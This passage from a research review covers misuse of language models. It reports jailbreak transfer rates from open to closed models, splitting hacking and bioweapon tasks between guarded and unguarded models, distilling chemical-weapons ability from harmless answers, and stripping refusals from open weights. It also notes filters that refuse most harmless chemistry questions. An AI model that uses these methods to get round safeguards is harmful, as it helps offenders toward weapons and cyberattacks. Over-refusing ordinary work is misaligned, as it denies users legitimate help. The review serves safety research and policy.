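Their experiments agreed with the theory. Disturbances of the representation that broke one language model overwhelmingly failed on others, while text attacks prepared on two models that accept images had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others. Gupta and colleagues argue that images given to such models behave more like disturbances of the representation, which would explain why image jailbreaks have carried over so badly. Later results in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) fit this explanation. An attack image made on a small open model got harmful answers from GPT-5 26% of the time, compared with 24% with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 20% with the image and 30% with no attack.

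A text attack's effect on refusal matters most to whether it carries over. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 attack strings on each of four small open models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and treated the average difference as the direction of refusal. Strings that pushed the activity further away from refusal were more likely to work on requests they weren't generated for. Whether two requests had similar meanings made little difference. Most of the analysis covers transfer between requests within one model, and only one pair of models was compared.

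Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, prepared attacks on published models and tried them on private models fine-tuned from either those models or unrelated ones. The attacks carried over best to private models fine-tuned from the model the attack was prepared on. A company that builds a private product on a published model therefore gives attackers a close copy to practise on, even if it never releases its own version.

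Jailbreaks carry over better between copies of the same original model than between models that were only trained the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small models the same safety training, twice each, and compared which jailbreaks worked. The results for two safety-trained copies of one model had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the original models were trained on the same data from different random starts, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed too. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared an original model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data.

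An attacker with many templates loses much less effectiveness when moving from one model to another. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from a new training run. These models were tiny by current standards, and models with strong safeguards may share fewer weaknesses.

This may be why studies disagree about models from the same company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which drew on a public contest to attack 22 models, found that the same attacks tended to work on models from the same provider. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of input on which five models failed and found no such pattern. The failures of three Claude models overlapped with one another by 48% to 55%, while those of Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies, overlapped by 69%.

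### Current rates against closed models

In *JailBound* (2026), researchers prepared attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and tried them unchanged on other models. The table shows their results for closed models alongside the rates already given for the strongest attack prepared on Qwen3-8B and the image attack prepared on Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Attack prepared on | Closed target | Success rate |
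|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (image) | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (image) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different harmful requests and the Qwen3-8B figures include only attacks that had already succeeded on the source model. Still, text attacks developed on small open models can work on commercial ones, and a 20% success rate is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

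None of these targets was a leading model by mid-2026, and the best-guarded systems have improved. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI. They randomly combined publicly known jailbreaking techniques into 1,000 attacks and counted those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Another 500 attacks that experts put together didn't break the last two either. These results are good evidence that publicly known attacks don't work on every model. The study was not strictly a transfer test, since nobody prepared the attacks on a particular source model, and it left out methods that adapt to the target's replies.

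Finding a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58, so an offender can use Grok 4.5 itself for any task it can do. He needs an attack that transfers to other models only for tasks beyond the weakly guarded ones. If the more capable models are also better guarded, a transferred attack is least likely to work on the models he needs it for.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the resistance comes from separate filters. Meade and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions about closed models because they couldn't know which filters the companies used or whether the companies had already blocked the published attacks. A transfer rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore reflects both the model and any safeguards its developer has added around it.

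Researchers can separate the two on open models. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna, one of the models from the 2023 experiments. One attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time when a separate classifier checked the requests and answers. A second kind of attack got past the same classifier 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort. Five of the other six safeguards had no measurable effect on the first attack. All seven together refused 83% of harmless requests in one test.

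The attackers in that study knew which safeguard they faced and prepared for it. An offender practising on a published model usually has no copy of the target company's filter, so his jailbreak must also get past a safeguard he couldn't test it against. That should make transfer to a filtered service harder than 3% or 19% suggests, although no experiment described here measures this directly.

Defenders can also use transfer to detect attacks. Cai and colleagues first pass each incoming request to a very small open model and check its draft answers for harmful content. Jailbreaks written for a large model often produce at least a few harmful drafts from the small one, while ordinary requests almost never do. Compared with a filter that checks only the request, this cut the share of missed attacks by 32% on average and still handled 98% of harmless requests correctly. The reduction varied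 widely, from 57% for the 2023 method to 8% for another.

### Weak safeguards or published weights?

The baseline for a spillover is the same model with strong safeguards, so transfer counts as a spillover only if more reliable refusals would make C's model less useful for practising attacks.

Several results suggest that a well-guarded model might be a better practice target for attackers than a weakly guarded one. The imitator models that Angell and colleagues trained kept their refusals but still became better practice targets. Ball and colleagues found that attacks carried over more often from the better-guarded of two models to the other than in the opposite direction. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports the same asymmetry among open models of different strengths.

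The most detailed evidence comes from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The contest tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so the results may not apply fully to jailbreaks. The 464 participants worked through a website and had no access to any model's weights, so the contest tested only how well the models were guarded. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

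Results from Meade and colleagues give some support to the reasonable argument that weak refusals make attacks easier to prepare. Their search found working strings faster on models with only light safety training. On thoroughly trained models, it often found nothing useful, even against the model under attack. A hundred attacks developed on a lightly trained model may serve an offender better than a single excellent attack developed on a thoroughly trained one.

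In the contest, about 1% of attempts on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, and more than 10% of the sampled successes also worked on Opus 4.5, so a thousand attempts would yield about ten successful attacks, at least one of which would carry over. A thousand attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, would yield about 85 successful attacks, so a carry-over rate of 1.2% would be enough to match Sonnet. Qwen's carry-over rate was 0%, but the experiment tested only about 200 attacks per source model on average and could easily have missed a true rate of 1%. A model that is easier to break could therefore yield as many attacks that work on Opus 4.5 even if a smaller share of them carry over, though there is no evidence in the data that this happens. A thousand attempts on Opus 4.5 itself would have yielded about five successes, so practising on another model is worthwhile only if direct attempts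 are risky or expensive.

The contest can't show what participants learned as they went. They could develop an idea on an easy model and refine it on a harder one, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the measured transfer between models. A weak model might be useful to attackers for practice even if none of the attacks that beat it work on other models.

The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because the user can weaken the refusals on his own copy. He can't easily create a capable model whose internals resemble the target's, but the developer gives him one by publishing the weights, however well the model refuses. Most of the harm by this route therefore probably comes from the release of weights and the similarity between models, and only a small part from weak refusal training. Stricter refusals in C's model would do little to protect A and B. Angell and colleagues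 recommend classifiers outside the model, which A and B could install without C's cooperation.

Users of a closed model with weak safeguards don't have its weights, so they have to practise attacks by sending it one attempt after another. A developer that monitors its service can notice this and ban them. If C runs a closed model and nobody reads the logs, attackers can practise on it without that risk.

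## Experiments that use a guarded model's outputs in an unguarded one

A jailbreak gets a guarded model to break its rules. An offender doesn't need one if he asks the guarded model only for answers it gives to anybody and does the harmful part with a model that doesn't refuse. Making the guarded model harder to jailbreak therefore doesn't stop him.

### Splitting a job between two models

Many harmful tasks combine a difficult, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes and tests the problem this creates. In one experiment, the task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, of the kind someone might slip into a shared software project. The strong models, three versions of Claude 3, nearly always refused. Most of the five weaker open models complied, but they often wrote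 programs that didn't work. The researchers therefore asked a strong model for a sound program, without mentioning the flaw, and then had a weak model add the flaw.

The table shows how often this worked across 300 pairs of program and flaw. The "alone" column gives the better result from two attempts with a single model, asking it for everything at once and having it do both parts in turn.

| Model that adds the flaw | Alone | With a program from Claude 3 Opus |
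|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% |

Using the guarded model's outputs raised Llama 2 70B's score by 40 points but Mixtral's by only 6, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the weak model. Splitting the task without a second model helped Llama little. It scored 3% when it did both parts itself.

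When a task was hard for a person to split, the weak model proposed harmless related problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. This raised Mixtral's success rate at writing hacking scripts from 11% to 22%. The rates are approximate because another model invented the tasks and GPT-4 graded the programs and scripts. However, only a very inaccurate grader could produce a jump from 3% to 43%.

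Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested the idea on newer models in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026). Their weak model carried out the whole task and sent a question to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 whenever it got stuck. The strong model received each question separately, with no information about what the answers were for. The researchers counted only tasks that the strong model could solve but refused under a strict policy, and that the weak model failed with the same tools but no help.

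Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run locally, solved 8 of 14 hacking puzzles with help from GPT-5.5 and 7 of 9 with help from Opus 4.8. The smaller Gemma 4 12B solved 2 of 21 and 4 of 15. On flaws in real software, Gemma 4 31B solved 3 of 9 tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2 of 3 with Opus 4.8, while Muse Glimmer 30B, a model of about the same size, solved none of 22 and none of 13. An offender's weak model has to be capable enough to identify what help it needs. In one case the researchers examined closely, Muse repeatedly prompted the strong model to read files that only Muse could open.

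The researchers added the strict policy in these hacking tests as an instruction. With only its usual safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved the same tasks when asked directly, so an offender wouldn't have needed to combine it with another model. The results show how much help an offender could still get if a developer did decide to withhold it. They also suggest that simply switching to an unguarded model matters more than adding a guarded model's help. Of the 32 hacking puzzles GPT-5.5 could solve, Gemma 4 31B solved 18 without help and 8 more with it, but couldn't solve the other 6.

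The same team tested questions about biological weapons, which GPT-5.5 does block. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100 against criteria written by a human expert. Gemma 4 31B averaged 62 alone, 75 with planning tools and access to the grading criteria, and 83 when it could also consult a strong model. Consultation therefore added 8 points, compared with 13 from the tools and criteria. It is unknown whether higher-scoring answers would help anyone in a laboratory.

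### Training the weak model on harmless answers

In the experiments above, the offender needs both models every time. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked whether he could take what he needs from the guarded model once and then do without it. They collected harmless answers from a guarded model on a subject close to the dangerous one, and used them to fine-tune open models whose refusals had already been removed. They then tested the fine-tuned models on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

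Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (F − W) ÷ (S − W)

W is the weak model's score before the training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of the strong model with no restrictions. Suppose the weak model scores 1.0 and the strong one 3.0. If training raises the weak model to 1.8, it has recovered 0.8 of a gap of 2.0, or 40%. This percentage is the share of the gap recovered, not the share of tasks the model can complete. It is negative if training lowers the weak model's score and exceeds 100% if the weak model overtakes the strong one.

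Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap on average when trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. Training each open model on its own answers to similar questions, or separately on chemistry textbooks, gave small gains or made the model worse. The guarded model's answers therefore contributed something that extra practice and freely available textbooks did not.

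Four things changed the size of the gain:

- **The strong model's ability.** Each newer model from Anthropic or OpenAI made a better teacher. Answers from Claude Opus 4 brought Llama to 71.1%.
- **The amount of data.** Some tasks kept improving up to 10,000 examples and others stopped at about 500. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues put the amount needed for a significant gain at about 1,000.
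- **The closeness of the subject.** Harmless answers from the nearest branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 11.2% for a more distant branch of chemistry. If the open model had merely copied the strong one's style, the subject would have mattered much less.
- **Whether the answers were harmful.** Training on answers about chemical weapons, leaving out the substances used in the test, recovered 50.9%. Harmless answers were thus about two thirds as effective.

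The 71.1% figure was still calculated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, so it shows an open model approaching an older closed one. If Claude Opus 4 is better at these tasks, as its value as a teacher suggests, Llama was further behind Opus than 71.1% implies.

An AI model graded the answers here too, by comparing parts of each one with reference answers. To check the grader, the researchers had chemical weapons experts pick the more useful answer in each of 120 pairs. The grader agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A simpler method that counts technical keywords agreed 75% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would have agreed 72% of the time. The grader was worse at spotting errors, and marked answers down for only about half of the realistic mistakes the researchers planted in good answers. A single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so the scores are probably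 a better guide to which answer is better than to whether either would work.

### Which developer's safeguards matter

A harmless answer from a guarded model becomes dangerous only when another model will put it to harmful use. The last rows of the first table show this most directly. Claude 3 Opus supplied the same sound program whether Llama 2 70B or a second copy of Opus had to add the flaw. With Llama 2 70B, 43% of attempts succeeded, and with the second copy of Opus, none did.

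The harm can't be divided neatly between the two developers, because either one alone could have prevented nearly all of it. If Llama 2 70B were the only weak model and its developer had never released it, the success rate would have fallen from 43% to zero. If Anthropic had withheld Opus, the rate would have fallen to 3%. But Anthropic could have prevented the harm only by refusing to write ordinary programs, while Llama's developer just needed to make its model refuse to add security flaws.

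Russinovich's and Kaunismaa's teams both started from copies of open-weight models with the refusals removed, so stricter refusal training in the originals would have made no difference unless it was hard to undo. As with transferred jailbreaks, much of the harm then comes from publishing the weights. Training a weak model on a guarded model's outputs requires control over the weak model's weights, or at least permission to fine-tune it, while splitting a job between the two works with any weak model that complies.

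This route also shortens the lead time that protects the public from the hardest tasks. In the earlier example of three developers, A's model had a capability of 100, C's had 70, and the most dangerous tasks needed 90. Closing 40% of the gap between A and C would raise C's model to 82, which isn't enough, but closing two thirds would raise it to 90. In practice, gains are confined to the subject of the training data, so C's model might catch up in chemistry and stay behind in everything else.

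### What filters can do

An output filter is designed to block harmful answers, and these answers are harmless, so it can stop them only if it also blocks innocent material. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their method on a demonstration system from Anthropic whose filters had held up well against thousands of hours of jailbreaking. The system refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions, which would make it very hard for chemistry students to use. They then asked harmless questions from other subjects that involve some chemistry, and got about 4,000 usable answers. Llama recovered 49% of the gap with these answers, compared with 47% with chemistry answers from an unfiltered Claude model, so the filter gave no measurable protection against this method.

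Filters have some effect when the offender's questions reveal his purpose. In the biology test, Russinovich and colleagues found the smallest gains at the steps where the purpose was hardest to hide, and GPT-5.5's filter tended to block more of the questions where gains were low. Filters also keep harmful answers out of an offender's training data, which reduced the gain by about a third in the chemistry experiments.

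Monitoring an account over time ought to work better. A developer can notice a thousand detailed questions on one branch of chemistry, though a chemical company might ask as many. Splitting a job leaves less to notice, and in one successful run Gemma needed to consult the guarded model only three times. An offender can also spread questions over several accounts or companies, so that no single account or company receives them all.

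If an offender uses the training method, banning him may come too late, because he no longer needs the guarded model once he has his data. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities before giving them detailed scientific help. They also suggest that developers of open models test, before release, how much their models gain from this kind of training. Such a test would go out of date as stronger models became available to supply the training data.

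### Whether copies keep their teacher's refusals

Kaunismaa's team wanted a model without refusals, but a company that distils another company's model to get a cheaper one may want to keep the refusals. Distillation doesn't reliably transfer them along with the abilities.

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama 3 model, for about $12, on 25,000 harmless answers from a medical model. The trained model gave unsafe output on 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for the medical model and 46% for Llama 3 before the training. Llama 3 gained the medical model's knowledge but lost some of its safeguards, although the medical model's own safeguards were weak.

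A student model can stop refusing some harmful requests it used to refuse, even when its teacher and training data are harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on everyday tasks. On one test, the share of harmful requests that Gemma complied with rose from 16% to 51%, but only to 19% when the training text left out the markers that separate the speakers in a chat. Students trained without these markers also improved less at following instructions.

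Training a model on a guarded model's refusals does not reliably make it safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on a well-guarded OpenAI model's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak attempts in ten languages. Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%, while Llama's barely changed. About a third of the OpenAI model's responses were borderline, such as careful discussions of a sensitive subject instead of plain refusals. Removing these reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it.

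The best-known released copies are the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from its R1 model. R1 itself went through a stage of safety training, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found none documented for the copies. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that one of them failed on 80% of the requests in a standard test of harmful behaviour. Distillation may not have caused all of those failures, since the underlying Qwen model may not have refused much either. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that the copies got 74% correct on a Chinese test of recognising risky content, compared with 76% for the models they were built on. Further safety training raised the copies' score to 83%, so a developer that checks for the loss can repair at least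 some of it.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Conversely, a student model may pick up a bad trait from data that shows no sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment, in which a teacher model was told to love cats and then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers threw out anything that wasn't a properly formatted number sequence and trained a student on the rest. The student became more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

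Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A small training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's then tends to move the rest of the student toward the teacher too. Later work also found that a shared base model matters a great deal, though it isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), when small teacher and student models started out identical, the student showed more of the trait than every comparison model in 97% of runs, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, this fell to 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model led another Qwen model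 to name cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama model did so in only a few percent.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student model's weights. Most of these studies train only a small add-on, which takes less compute. Tang and colleagues did find the effect with full training, but in a much smaller model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result but found almost no effect in one of the three model families it tested.

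A model can pick up weakened refusals by training on another model's answers to harmless questions. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher model's refusals to varying degrees, had it answer harmless questions, and trained a student with the same base model on the answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's compliance therefore rose by 54 percentage points, or 61% of the teacher's 88-point rise. The effect was weaker in Llama 2, whose student complied with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%, and with 33% when the teacher complied with 97%.

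One developer's weak safeguards can therefore carry over to another's model without either intending it. The risk is highest for the many companies that build on the same few open-weight models and train on one another's outputs. Reading the training data won't reveal the problem, so König and colleagues advise testing the student model with harmful requests after training. A developer that trains its own base model from scratch faces less risk from number sequences, which carry preferences only weakly between unrelated models. Ordinary prose may be riskier, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which it carried preferences between model families.

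## Tests of open-weight models: removing safeguards and catching up in capability

The researchers who split hacking tasks between two models and those who trained a model on harmless chemistry answers started with open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed. If removal is always that easy, an open-weight model is safe only to the extent that it lacks dangerous abilities. The safeguards on closed models then keep an ability from offenders only until an open-weight model acquires it. How long those safeguards protect the public depends on how hard it is to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and how many months open-weight models trail closed ones.

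### How fine-tuning removes refusals

By 2023 researchers knew that refusal training was fragile. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that users could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on common, harmless datasets. This weakened refusals less than deliberate attempts did, but a company that fine-tuned a model on its own documents could still make it less safe. More recently, the distilled Gemma model lost many of its refusals after training on everyday tasks.

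Deliberately removing safeguards has since become routine. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* therefore criticises developers of earlier open-weight models for testing only how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. It describes a different kind of test that OpenAI ran on its own model.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the model's two versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker who had machine-learning skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI used the system that trains its own reasoning models to run reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Few real attackers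 could do as well, which is appropriate for a worst-case estimate.

The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Minor adjustments to the training preserved its scores on general tests.

To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. They then compared it with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

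| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that aren't online | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

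SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It also scored higher than human experts on questions about biological threats that required long answers, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after being trained specifically on that task.

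The same treatment barely improved the model's hacking. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 practice puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

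OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly, but not substantially, advance the biological abilities available in open-weight models, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. Its comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals or give most of them the same tools. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss did without a browser.

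The comparison with o3 is reassuring only to the extent that o3 itself was safe. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, the point at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. But OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that threshold. The study therefore supports publishing a model about as capable as o3, but provides little evidence on whether to publish one as capable as ChatGPT Agent. The study also recommends that developers assess both a release's absolute risk and the risk it adds beyond existing models.

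Stricter refusals in gpt-oss would have made no difference to the attacker OpenAI imagined. They probably wouldn't have stopped a much poorer one either, since other researchers had already removed refusals from open-weight models with ordinary fine-tuning. The spillover from weak refusal training is therefore small, at least for skilled offenders.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

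Filtering the training data should protect a model for longer than refusal training does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) concluded that filtering the pretraining data, the large collection of text that a model learns from first, builds in safeguards that resist tampering.

Light filtering may achieve little, however. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several general biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. A model can presumably learn most facts from half as many mentions of them. OpenAI's researchers inferred that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the missing half of the general biology data. They didn't test this, and they list that omission among the reasons their study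 may have underestimated the worst case.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, filtered training data to limit a model's hacking ability. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Although Moonshot hadn't set out to teach the model to hack, Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

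Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a build trained without these cuts. The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered build solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the same test, the original Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, scored 85.7%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

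Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the unfiltered build's gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). Most of the gain probably came from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. OpenAI's experiment supports this explanation, since hacking exercises hardly improved gpt-oss, whose general weaknesses as an agent held it back. Nearly all programming practice also gives a model some preparation for hacking, so filtering may work better in biology, where an offender needs particular facts that appear in a limited number of documents.

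The score of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also limited what Moonshot's precaution could achieve. An offender who wants the open-weight model that does best on this test can use DeepSeek's. The filtering therefore lowered the best score available to him from 90.5% to 85.7%, and the further drop in Moonshot's model to 81.0% made no difference to him. This is an example of the weakest-link rule between two open-weight developers, although it is also consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, which was only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability.

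Moonshot compared two finished builds, so its scores don't show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore by training the filtered model on security material. K3.1 Pro's refusals offer little additional protection. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after they bypassed its refusals.

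### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

If an open-weight model's safeguards add little protection, the date it acquires a dangerous ability matters a great deal. In July 2026 AISI published an estimate of how far the leading open-weight models were behind closed models in hacking. It matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

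AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically trained person with little security experience could do to those that require more than ten years in the field. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

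| Open-weight model | 70 short tasks | 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, better than it fits V4-Pro. On the long attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been among the best at hacking, so its lag there was more than seven months.

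The short tasks are the stronger evidence because there are many more of them. A model can also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their capability.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and an offender who rents hardware to run the model might pay more or less. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past this.

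The July study measured how long open-weight models had taken to catch up in the past, so it couldn't show whether they would match newer closed models as quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before those jumps.

Tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that same month, at first suggested that they would not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far a model gets from triggering each flaw towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American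 models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control, whereas the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder thought this difference might reflect the limits of what a model can learn from closed models' filtered answers.

Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed to complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints.

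UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' separate safeguards for these tests. They left Kimi K3's on, but those safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore compare the models' abilities, not how much help an offender could get from them. Multiplying capability by the chance of getting past the safeguards, as in the example of the three developers, gives a rough estimate of that help. An offender who got past the American safeguards less than 42% of the time would score higher on ExploitBench with Kimi K3, because 0.42 × 76.2 is about 32, Kimi K3's score. But Kimi K3 would not have helped an offender who needed full control of the browser, so the American safeguards still mattered for that purpose.

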